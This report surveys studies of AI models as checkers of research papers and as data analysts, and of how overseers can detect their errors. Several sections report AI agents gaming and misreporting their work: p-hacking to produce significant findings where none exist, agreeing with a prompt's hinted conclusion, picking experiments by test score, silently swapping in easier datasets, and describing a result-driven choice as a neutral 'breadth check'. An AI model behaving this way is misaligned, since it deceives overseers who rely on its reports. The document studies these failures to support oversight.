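Running o3 several times helped. On the measure Son and colleagues used for repeated runs, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four. If every error had been equally hard and the runs independent, o3 would have found 56% in four runs (1 − 0.816⁴), so some errors were evidently much harder for it than others. In four runs it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs, but none of the 27 duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures.

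Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used a larger set of 245 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, each with a comment naming the critical error. A model could list up to five problems per paper. It scored a hit if both judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that one of those problems was the error the author had named. The same judges decided whether each of the other problems it listed was correct.

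| Model, tested in mid-2025 | Papers in which it found the admitted error | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 23.3% |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 36.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the fewest errors because it reported no problems in 64.9% of the papers, all of which had a critical error. Its precision looks good partly because it is averaged only over the papers in which the model reported a problem.

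The precision column is only a rough guide, since no expert checked the objections and the two judges often disagreed. Gemini marked 55.0% of o3's objections as correct, while o3 marked 36.9% of its own as correct. The gap was wider on whether o3 had found the admitted error, which Gemini marked as found in 80.4% of papers and o3 in 50.2%. Zhang and Abernethy thought Gemini was too lenient. In one case, a model had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, the author had reported an error in equation 13, and Gemini rated it extremely likely that the two were the same equation.

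o3 found 21% of the errors in SPOT and 48% of those in the withdrawn papers, partly because SPOT included 27 errors involving duplicated figures. Without them, o3's recall on SPOT would have been about 30%. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in mathematics and physics, and o3 was good at equations. SPOT's scoring was stricter in one respect too, because a model had to give the right location as well as the right description.

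Neither test provides much evidence about whether models can catch the flaws in the clinic report. Only 4 of SPOT's 91 errors concerned statistical reporting, and 2 more concerned experimental set-up. In the other test, only 10 of the 245 papers came from fields such as statistics, biology and economics. Errors that authors admit also tend to be ones they can't easily dispute. A mathematician will usually concede that a sign in an equation is wrong, but an analyst who learns that a constant rule is more accurate than the model may reply that the model is useful anyway and withdraw nothing.

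This kind of test measures recall on flaws that somebody had already found. The health authority could build one by giving an overseer the original versions of old reports that it had to correct. But if its staff had never noticed misused shrinkage, the test would contain no examples of it, and an overseer that also never noticed it could still get a perfect score.

### Objections that experts checked

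*To Err Is Human*, published in December 2025, measured the precision of a GPT-5-based checker on real papers. One copy of GPT-5 lists possible mistakes, and a second rechecks each one, drops those it classifies as false alarms and marks any that could change a result or mislead a reader. A smaller model sorts the remaining mistakes by type, and GPT-5 then suggests a correction for each. The process costs less than 50 cents per paper.

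The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences and the machine-learning journal TMLR. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. More than half of the mistakes were in mathematics, such as a wrong formula or a gap in a proof. The share of papers with at least one potentially serious mistake ranged from 23.8% at ICLR to 36.0% in TMLR.

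The researchers themselves judged 316 of the checker's objections to 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes serious, and the checker had marked 62 of those as serious. One confirmed mistake was describing a dataset as having 30 million sentence pairs when it had about 0.3 million. Another was a theorem that a reviewer disproved with a counterexample. A more typical mistake was giving 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table.

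False alarms mostly came from the checker misreading the page. In one paper, the software that converted the file to text lost a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. In another, the authors used Z for a list of probabilities and defined it clearly, but the checker objected, probably because most papers use Z for something else.

GPT-5 is a better model than o3, but much of the gap between this 83% and SPOT's 6% comes from judging objections by whether they are true instead of whether they are on a list. If the researchers had used SPOT's rule and accepted only one listed error for each of the 60 papers, the checker's precision would have been at most 19%. Even if it had found all 60 errors, its other 256 objections would have counted as false.

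The 83% deserves some caution because the people who confirmed the objections had built the checker, and they drew the 60 papers from those in which it had already reported a potentially serious mistake. Its precision could be different on other papers. The checker found only 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted. If planted mistakes are as easy to find as natural ones, these figures suggest that the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60).

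The average number of reported mistakes at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer files explain some of this, since the conference began requiring appendices in the main file only in 2024. But the rise remained when the researchers checked just the first ten pages of each paper. The checker might also have raised more false alarms on newer papers, for example because they use less familiar notation. For that to explain the whole increase, its precision would have had to fall from 83% on 2021 papers to about 54% on 2025 papers, which seems unlikely. More plausibly, papers were written less carefully, or at least contained more mathematics to get wrong.

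With a precision of 83%, the checker is useful to an author who wants a list of things to fix. It is not useful for deciding which papers need a person's attention, because it flags 99% of papers. The checker raised 53 false alarms in 60 papers, so a flawless paper would probably get about one objection.

The checker would be even less useful on the clinic report, for a different reason. It is instructed to report only mistakes with a clear right answer and to ignore matters of judgement, including the design of experiments. This probably helped its precision a great deal. But the choices of shrinkage target and baseline are matters of judgement, and a checker limited more strictly to indisputable mistakes will miss more flaws of this kind.

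### Counterexamples in mathematics

Mathematicians can check objections more easily, because one counterexample proves a theorem false. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes an October study by MathArena, a group that tests models on mathematics. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from 656 papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026 and searched for explicit counterexamples, which then went through a verification step.

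| Worst problem found | 656 papers to July 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Literal wording fails, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The model found counterexamples in 64% of the older papers and major errors in 6%, so an error count is hard to interpret without a definition of severity.

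The fall from 6% to 1.5% is probably real, although the second figure is only 2 papers out of 137. If the true rate had stayed at 6%, there would have been about a 1% chance of finding two or fewer. Proofs and Prompts offers two explanations. Authors may now run their drafts through a model and fix the errors it finds before posting. More of the recent papers are also partly AI-generated, and errors in arguments written by a model may be harder for models to spot.

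Either explanation would make a clean result less reassuring. If authors have already fixed every error a model can find, a second check with the same model will find almost nothing, even if other errors remain. Overseers of automated reports are usually in this position, because the systems that write the reports often include several rounds of model review.

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI over several months to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed that all five were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a calculation that had been in doubt for some time. Five out of five is encouraging but isn't much evidence about precision, since a checker whose flags are right only 55% of the time would get the same result about once in twenty attempts.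 Castillo-Ramirez also couldn't tell how many mistakes remained in the papers that the AI passed.

### The 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced on X that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and given thousands a more thorough check. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, replied that many of the errors were the model's, not the astronomers'. Durrett (2026) explains in *In defense of astrophysics* that the 50,000 papers went through a shallow screen for signs such as plagiarised text, leftover chatbot phrases and retractions, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, starting with the 200 most cited.

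The difference greatly changes the apparent error rate. Dividing 872 by 50,000 gives fewer than 2 errors per 100 papers, while dividing it by 659 gives 132. The lower rate would suggest that errors are rare in astrophysics. The higher rate implies that leading papers average more than one major error each, an extraordinary finding if the objections were right.

Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the claimed errors in papers he knew. The first item on the audit's list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and others about how the chemical make-up of galaxies relates to their mass. Astronomers estimate the share of heavy elements in a galaxy from its light, using conversion formulas called calibrations, which can give different answers. The paper says its simulations match observations of galaxies at different periods in the universe's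 history. Opus 5.5 objected that this agreement relies on mixing calibrations across those periods.

The objection seems sensible, since nobody should compare a hospital's readmission rates if it counted readmissions within 30 days one year and within 60 days the next. Torrey replied that the claim of a match is perhaps generous, but that evidence supports it and it isn't an error. He added that the audit's proposed correction was barely readable and relied too heavily on one calibration, which specialists generally avoid because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey had no obvious motive to protect the paper, since he co-authored another paper that criticises the same claim.

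Torrey has the stronger argument, because he knows how his field treats calibrations and the model's objection apparently didn't account for that. Still, a referee could reasonably have raised the objection in a review, and the authors might have softened a sentence in response. It became a false alarm when it appeared in a list of major errors. Some of the other disputed items may be easier to settle. The fourth, for example, is that a method for simulating exploding stars does not conserve momentum exactly, although its authors claim it does. An expert can check that by working through the equations, without judging how much leeway a claim should get.

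Durrett's reply doesn't establish how many of the 872 objections are wrong. Torrey picked papers he was familiar with, so the handful of items he chose can't be assumed to represent the rest. Astrophysicists could estimate the audit's precision to within about 14 percentage points by judging 50 objections chosen at random. In the study of Nature-family papers discussed below, scientists needed about nine and a half minutes per objection. At that pace, judging 50 would take about 8 hours, and judging all 872 would take about 138.

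That work falls on people who didn't ask for the audit. Durrett complains that the exercise has so far made people spend time fixing AI's errors, when the aim was for AI to fix theirs. A health authority would have the same problem if it sent its analysts every objection an overseer raised. It would do better to have someone check a sample first and forward the list only if most of the sample held up.

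### What 45 scientists thought of the objections

Unlike a counterexample, most objections to a paper are neither plainly true nor plainly false, so *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026) relied on experts in each paper's subfield. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

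The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they judged it correct, and its evidence only if they judged it at least somewhat significant. On a composite of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models scored about as well as that human reviewer. All three models scored higher than the lowest-rated human reviewer on correctness, significance and evidence.

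Yet the models made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewers did. They scored well because their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. Suppose 90% of a person's criticisms are correct, and half of those are also significant and well supported. Then 45% of the person's criticisms meet all three standards. If 80% of a model's criticisms are correct, and three quarters of those meet the other two standards, the model reaches 60%. Whether the model is the better reviewer depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A journal editor can ignore one, but a health authority might withdraw a sound report because of it.

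Two features of the design bias the comparison in opposite directions. Picking the best-rated of up to three human reviewers for each paper favours the humans, because some of them will have come first partly by luck. Instructing the models to make at most five criticisms per paper favours the models, because a reviewer with that limit will leave out trivial points. The human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average, and reviewers who also asked for small clarifications lowered their own average ratings, even if their most important point was better than anything the models wrote.

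Besides the paper itself, the models could open supplementary files and, for 74% of the papers, the authors' code. One AI criticism of a chemistry paper was that a calculation would fail when two of its inputs became nearly identical. It quoted the paper, the line of code that ran the calculation and a warning from the software's manual, and cited a small test that had reportedly produced the failure. A human reviewer of the same paper had suggested a comparison with another common method. A person could make the kind of point the AI made, but rarely has time to check it.

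Criticisms from pairs of AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. About 26% of the AI criticisms raised an issue that no human reviewer had mentioned. Adding one model to a group of human reviewers should therefore bring in new objections, but a second and third model will bring in fewer.

The overlap between reviewers' findings also helps to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Similarly, suppose one reviewer finds 10 real flaws in a set of reports and a second finds 8, including 4 of the first reviewer's 10. If the second reviewer found the same share of all the flaws, 40%, there are about 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 in total, and the two together have found 14. This assumes that the reviewers work independently. Two similar models might have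 7 flaws in common, which would give an estimate of 8 ÷ 0.7, or about 11, and suggest that they had found nearly all of them. The health authority would get a more reliable estimate by pairing a model with a statistician.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an objection is right than agreement between two people, because models that have learned the same conventions can misread a paper in the same way.

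The researchers identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that the human reviews didn't share. Three of these caused most of the incorrect criticisms:

- Models knew too little about the accepted methods of a subfield, which is also what Torrey's objection to the astrophysics audit amounts to.
- They lost track of material in long papers and supplements, and so complained that something was missing when it was there.
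- They treated minor issues as serious.

A short clinic report would reduce the second problem but not the first, because a model may lack information about how hospitals in the region define a readmission or which clinics take the most difficult cases.

### Paid reviewers against Opus 4.8

Newer models have done better still. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with unusually good human reviewers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on colleagues' drafts before journal submission. The service had 124 papers and 134 human reviews written between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

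Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. The first time, it had only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers. The second time, it had a prompt written specially for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews on a list of topics it had drawn up beforehand from the paper alone. Former editors of major journals judged a sample of the paired reviews without knowing which were the AI's.

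Both kinds of judge preferred the AI reviews by wide margins on every criterion. The AI reviews contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the rate in the human reviews. King and Worthington had expected a mixed result.

An AI judge might prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style to check for this. The human editors' agreement is also reassuring. However, not every other study matches their result. They cite a comparison of 119 articles from *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, in which human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. But in another study they cite, two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. The model used probably explains part of the disagreement, since Opus 4.8 is much more capable than older versions of ChatGPT.

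The finding about incorrect claims seems to contradict the study of Nature-family papers, in which models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers. Opus 4.8 is newer than the three models in that study, so it may be more accurate. But the two teams also checked correctness differently. King and Worthington compared the claims in each review with the manuscript, whereas the 45 scientists drew on their knowledge of the field. Checking against the manuscript will catch a false claim that a table is missing. It would probably not catch the objection about galaxy calibrations, which may describe the paper accurately but be wrong about what counts as an error.

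A lower rate of incorrect claims also doesn't always mean fewer incorrect claims, since an AI review with three times as many claims would contain about as many wrong ones.

The greater difficulty in applying this result to an overseer is that the reviewers had a different goal. RapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive and to help the author improve the paper, not to judge whether it is good enough to publish. King and Worthington contrast its reviews with those of journal reviewers who look for a fatal flaw on page 3 so that they can stop reading. A constructive review is more useful to an author with a draft, but a health authority about to spend money based on the clinic report needs to know of any fatal flaw.

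A review can be rated highly and still miss a serious statistical error. For example, one review of the clinic report might make twelve clear, correct and well-supported suggestions about the charts, the wording and the description of the data. Another might say only that Clinic A treats heart-failure patients and that the analysis pulled its rate towards the wrong average. Editors who compared the two on a dozen topics would prefer the first, and so would most authors, but only the second would stop the authority from planning for too few returning patients.

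## Flaws made during the analysis, and what code and logs reveal

Most of the checkers described so far worked from a finished document, which may not show how many analyses the AI system ran. For example, the clinic report's third finding would read the same and be consistent with the rest of the report whether the system had tested one subgroup or 20.

AI analysts sometimes disclose that they searched through many comparisons. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving data on 100 people to Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which a language model writes and runs code by itself, and asking whether there were any interesting patterns. It replied that it had compared all pairs of variables, and that the strongest result was that more educated people had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). If the dataset had ten variables, there were 45 pairs. If there were no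 real patterns and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be 58%. A reader can work this out only because the reply mentioned the other comparisons.

### How often AI analysts keep the best result

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often agents report a significant result when there is no effect. They simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of its 2,000 participants, so a single test planned in advance would be significant 5% of the time. Each dataset had nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured 6 and 12 months after the programme. In the prompt, they asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

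| Model, tested in 2026 | Reported a significant effect where none existed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Opus 5.5 could therefore have reached 54% just by picking the best of the 18. Luna must have searched further, probably by also varying the group of participants or the form of the regression, which the instructions left open.

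The individual analyses were fine. When Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written for this kind of data and ran them on new datasets with no effects, the results were significant 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as expected for a valid test. An overseer could read such a program line by line and find no mistake, because the problem is how the agent chose it.

Simulated data might encourage unusual behaviour, so the team also used data from three published economics studies. They shuffled who had received the treatment in two of them, as suggested earlier for the health authority, and added an imaginary treatment to the third. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of these 102 datasets.

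These rates depend on the request. A manager who asks for "the most compelling finding" invites a search for one, though probably without meaning to. Other kinds of pressure have less effect than they used to. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment in which agents adopted a political persona and tested whether immigration reduces support for welfare. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona, although Luna found an effect in 98% of the empty datasets.

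*p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant), describes a 2026 experiment in which Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. When the researchers presented the same request as a legitimate statistical exercise, both agents wrote code that tried many versions of the analysis and ranked them by significance. Few managers would make such an explicit request, so these refusals offer a health authority little protection.

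Such a search takes almost no time. The package includes a simulated dataset with no effect and 25,920 defensible ways to analyse it. Of these, 1,268 (4.9%) give a significant result, about as many as expected by chance. A program that started from the planned analysis and changed one choice at a time reached significance on 48% of datasets like this one, with a median time of about a second.

### Different answers from the same instructions

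Selection can also happen when no agent searches for anything. If the same instructions produce different results each time, a manager can run the system several times and forward the report that looks best.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) measured this variation in February with six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They chose a task that a junior analyst might get. The models had to combine 12 years of records on government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify reappointments, and test whether departments that made more appointments had a higher reappointment rate. Cui and Alexander tried 48 combinations of model, prompt style and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). They ran each combination ten times, for 480 attempts.

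The estimated slopes differed in size and even in sign. Results varied between identical runs at temperature zero, where one might expect the same output each time. Most runs showed no significant relationship, matching a human analyst's result, but a few would have led a reader to conclude that there was one.

Most of the variation came from how the programs prepared the data. Some left out files or read the years differently. When records were tied, the sort order determined which appointment counted as a person's first. Programs also differed in whether they kept records with no department name, which changed the number of cases in the regression. An overseer with the code can see these choices, which a methods paragraph would rarely mention.

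The models wrote their code without inspecting the output and revising it, so current agents may be more consistent. The human analyst's answer wasn't necessarily the right one, since the instructions left some details open. People reanalysing the same study also disagree. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compared reanalyses of published studies by language models and by people. The human reanalyses came within a strict tolerance of the original effect in only 28% of studies, and the models' estimates tended to vary most in the studies where the people's did. So an overseer whose number differs slightly from the report's hasn't necessarily found an error.

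Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at the whole range of results. For the clinic report, this would show whether the finding about the over-70s depends on how one run treated missing ages. Repeated runs might not reveal that the shrinkage target was wrong, because all of them could easily pull Clinic A towards the regional average.

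### Choosing an unsuitable test

An analyst with no interest in the outcome can still pick the wrong method. For human researchers, *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) treats unsuitable methods as a question of intelligence and p-hacking as one of integrity. The p-hacking experiments concern integrity, whereas Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to intelligence in *Fisher-R1*.

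The benchmark has 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each gives an agent a question, a dataset and a description of the data. The agent has to choose a statistical test, run it, report a p-value and conclude whether there is a significant effect. The answer key comes from rerunning the original analysis, and experts checked every task. The hard tasks need a specialised method or contain data that was deliberately damaged, for example with extreme values.

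| Model, tested in 2026 | Easy: right conclusion | Easy: p-value also close | Hard: right conclusion | Hard: p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Fisher-R1 is a small model that Miao and colleagues trained on simulated statistics problems, with rewards mainly for accurate p-values. It did better than GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks.

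A coin flip would pick the right one of the two possible conclusions half the time, so 58.3% on the hard tasks is poor. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because an attempt without a readable answer counted as wrong. The definition of a close p-value was generous. If the correct value was 0.03, anything from about 0.008 up to the 0.05 threshold counted. So when a model reached the right conclusion with a p-value outside that range, it had probably run a substantially different analysis.

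In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity. It identified a few extreme values but still used an ordinary linear regression, and those values made the result highly significant. A test based only on the order of the values found no significant relationship. The finished report would have contained a correctly calculated p-value from a common method.

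Miao and colleagues also examined the 213 tasks that a smaller version of Fisher-R1 got wrong. They attributed 78 failures to the choice of model or study design and 65 to the handling of bad data. They found no failure caused by miscalculating the p-value once the sample and method had been chosen, so checking the arithmetic would have caught none of these errors.

GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and newer models may choose better. The test also covers only single hypotheses. It doesn't measure whether an agent corrects for running 20 tests, so a perfect score would not make the clinic report's third finding trustworthy.

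### What a checker finds with the logs

In September 2025, Luo and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of checks with and without records. They first examined two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four kinds of failure. The systems had to write programs that learn to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues invented this task so that no system could have seen it in training.

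The first failure was choosing convenient benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods). Each system had to pick 4 of 20 datasets without being told how hard they were. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored the scores and picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of runs. In both cases, readers of the paper see only the results on the four chosen datasets.

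To test whether the systems trained their programs on the test data, the team made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong. With 20% wrong, even a perfect program should score only about 80%. Neither system trained on the test data. However, three of the 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy and a fourth reported 97%. In those runs it had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and its papers didn't always mention this. A reader of the paper would have seen an excellent result, without knowing that the wrong answers made a score of 100% implausible.

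The third possible failure was reporting only whichever of two equally good accuracy measures gave the better result. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of this, though Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended on which one the instructions listed first.

The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both selected results after the fact. A researcher should choose between experiments using training and validation data, and keep the test data for one final measurement. Picking an experiment for its test score is the same mistake as picking one subgroup out of 20 for its p-value. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's share rose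 from 1% to 10%.

Luo and colleagues then had a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash look for each failure in 200 projects, half of which contained it. They told the model which failure to look for, and it checked each project once using only the paper and once using the paper, logs and code.

| Failure | Paper alone: recall | Paper alone: false alarm rate | With logs and code: recall | With logs and code: false alarm rate |
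|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Giving the model the records as well as the paper raised its overall accuracy from 51.4% to 74.0%. With only the paper, it flagged training on test data more often in sound projects than in flawed ones. Adding the records doubled recall for selection after the fact and hardly changed the false alarm rate.

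This checker would be hard to rely on even with the logs and code. If 200 of 1,000 reports had a given failure, 21% of its flags from the paper alone would be correct, about the same as if it picked reports at random. With the logs and code, 39% would be correct.

A model from late 2026 would probably use the logs much better. It might also find more clues in the papers, but it couldn't find a list of abandoned experiments that a paper leaves out. The improvement from adding logs and code may be somewhat exaggerated, because Luo and colleagues inserted some of the failures by hand and edited the logs to match, which guaranteed that the logs contained evidence of them. They also added the logs and code together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

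An overseer should give more weight to what a log shows an agent doing than to the agent's explanation. In one of Gunsilius and colleagues' tests, Luna had to write about immigration and welfare for a think tank. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", yet it had logged the extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The list of six regressions is useful evidence, but a checker that accepted Luna's explanation would be misled. Logs can also be incomplete, since OpenAI's models show users only a summary of their reasoning.

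### Running the analyst again

A complete log shows how many analyses an agent ran, but it may not show whether the results influenced its choice. Gunsilius and colleagues found a way to measure this influence by resetting the agent and giving it the same task with different data.

They begin with the agent's chosen analysis and its p-value, u. They draw many random parts of the dataset and run the chosen analysis on each, which divides them into favourable parts, where the p-value is u or lower, and the rest. A fresh copy of the agent then analyses each part without knowing about the original run. Let a₁ be the share of favourable parts on which it chooses the same analysis again, and a₀ the share of the others. If there is no real effect, a fraction u of datasets look this favourable by chance. Among the datasets on which the agent chooses this analysis, the fraction that look this favourable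 is

corrected p = (u × a₁) ÷ (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

If the agent ignores the results, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. If the clinic system instead picks the over-70s on 40% of the favourable parts and 2% of the others, its p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.0194), or 0.38, which is no evidence that the calls work.

One test used real data from a well-known study of 410 fast-food restaurants, which compared employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Luna reported that employment had risen, with a p-value of 0.025. Over 3,000 further runs, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable parts and 7.2% of the others. Correcting for this difference raises the p-value to 0.043, with a margin of error that extends to 0.052, just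 above the usual 0.05 threshold.

GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these analyses and judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound. It may well have been right about nearly all of them, because there are several reasonable ways to count a restaurant's employees. But Luna was at least twice as likely to use a given method when it gave the most significant result, and a review of a single analysis cannot detect that pattern.

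Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such pattern on the same data. It declined to lead with its most striking result, explaining that the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. It often recognised the famous study, but it behaved the same way when the researchers disguised the data. However, it also reported significant effects in 74% of the empty datasets, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

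On the simulated trials, the correction reduced Luna's significant findings from 98% to 5%. But when the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the effect only 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test planned in advance. The method also needs hundreds of runs for each finding, and sometimes the agent never chooses the original analysis again, which leaves nothing to estimate. An authority might reasonably use it before spending millions on follow-up calls, but not for every routine report.

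### Reproducing a result

The simplest way to use the code is to run it and check whether it produces the numbers in the report. *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (Lakens, 2026) describes a program that does this for papers without using AI. Because code written by someone else could delete files or send data over the internet, the program can run it in a closed environment with no internet connection and a ten-minute limit.

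Lakens demonstrated the check in October on two versions of a classroom experiment in which students named the ink colour of words, such as "red" printed in green. In the good version, the code calculates every reported number. In the flawed version, Lakens typed in the results by hand, included a data value that the described analysis left out, reported results that the code never calculates, and made the code crash before its last analysis. The check distinguished the two versions, but one example prepared by its developer doesn't show how often it works on other people's papers.

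Agents can check whether results reproduce when the code is incomplete or needs repairs. In a June test by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex attempted 221 reproduction tasks from 54 social science papers (Vaughan, 2026, *SocSci-Repro-Bench*). When the prompt suggested that the results would hold up, Codex's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1% on results that do reproduce and fell from 90% to 60% on those that don't (Vaughan, 2026, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*).

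If 800 of 1,000 results reproduce, and every wrong verdict is either a mistaken pass or a mistaken rejection, that prompt would raise Codex's overall accuracy from 68% to 71%. But Codex would also pass 80 bad results instead of 20, and the share of its passes that are wrong would triple from 4% to 12%. An authority should therefore not tell a checking agent that it expects the report to be correct.

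Vaughan also describes a companion experiment in which a similar hint raised the share of agents' verdicts supporting a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The statistical analysis stayed the same, but the agents left some of its results out of their reports. Rerunning their code would have confirmed the numbers they did report.

A rerun can confirm a result that isn't valid, as a repeated study can. The clinic report's code would give 18%, 84% and p = 0.03 again, with the same shrinkage target, baseline and choice of subgroup. The 92% confidence is the only one of the four findings a rerun might catch, since probably no code calculates it. A sound result can also fail to reproduce for trivial reasons, such as a renamed file.

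Reproducing the work is still a useful first step, because an overseer with working code can change one decision at a time. Jessica (2026) points out in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that anyone can now ask Claude Code to replicate a paper's analysis and then add variations. Running every reasonable version is called multiverse analysis. For Clinic A, it would show how much the estimate depends on the shrinkage target, but only if somebody thought to include the specialist clinics' average among the variations.

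### The records to ask for

The four flaws require different records, and the finished document usually contains only a few of them.

| Flaw | Records | What the checker can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Misused shrinkage | Patients and readmissions at each clinic; the group whose average served as the target; the values of σ and τ; a list of later steps that used the shrunk rates | Recalculate Clinic A's rate from 6 of 20, look for double shrinkage, and compare predicted with actual readmissions for each type of clinic |
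| Wrong baseline | The prediction and outcome for every test case; the score of the constant rule and of every other baseline the system tried; the figures for all available years | Score the model against a stronger alternative, or start the comparison in a different year |
| Selection effect | Every analysis the system ran, including those in abandoned drafts and unsent reports; any plan written beforehand; the number of patients left after each exclusion | Count the tests and correct the p-value, and check whether patients had to stay out of hospital to enter a group |
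| Invented confidence measure | The code or prompt that produced the number; the exact claim it refers to; earlier claims with the same label and how they turned out | Find out whether a calculation lies behind the number, and compare it with the system's track record |

Each analysis should also come with the name and size of the data file it used. Without those, an overseer could miss a substitution like the one Luo and colleagues found, where a system replaced its dataset with an easier one without reporting the change.

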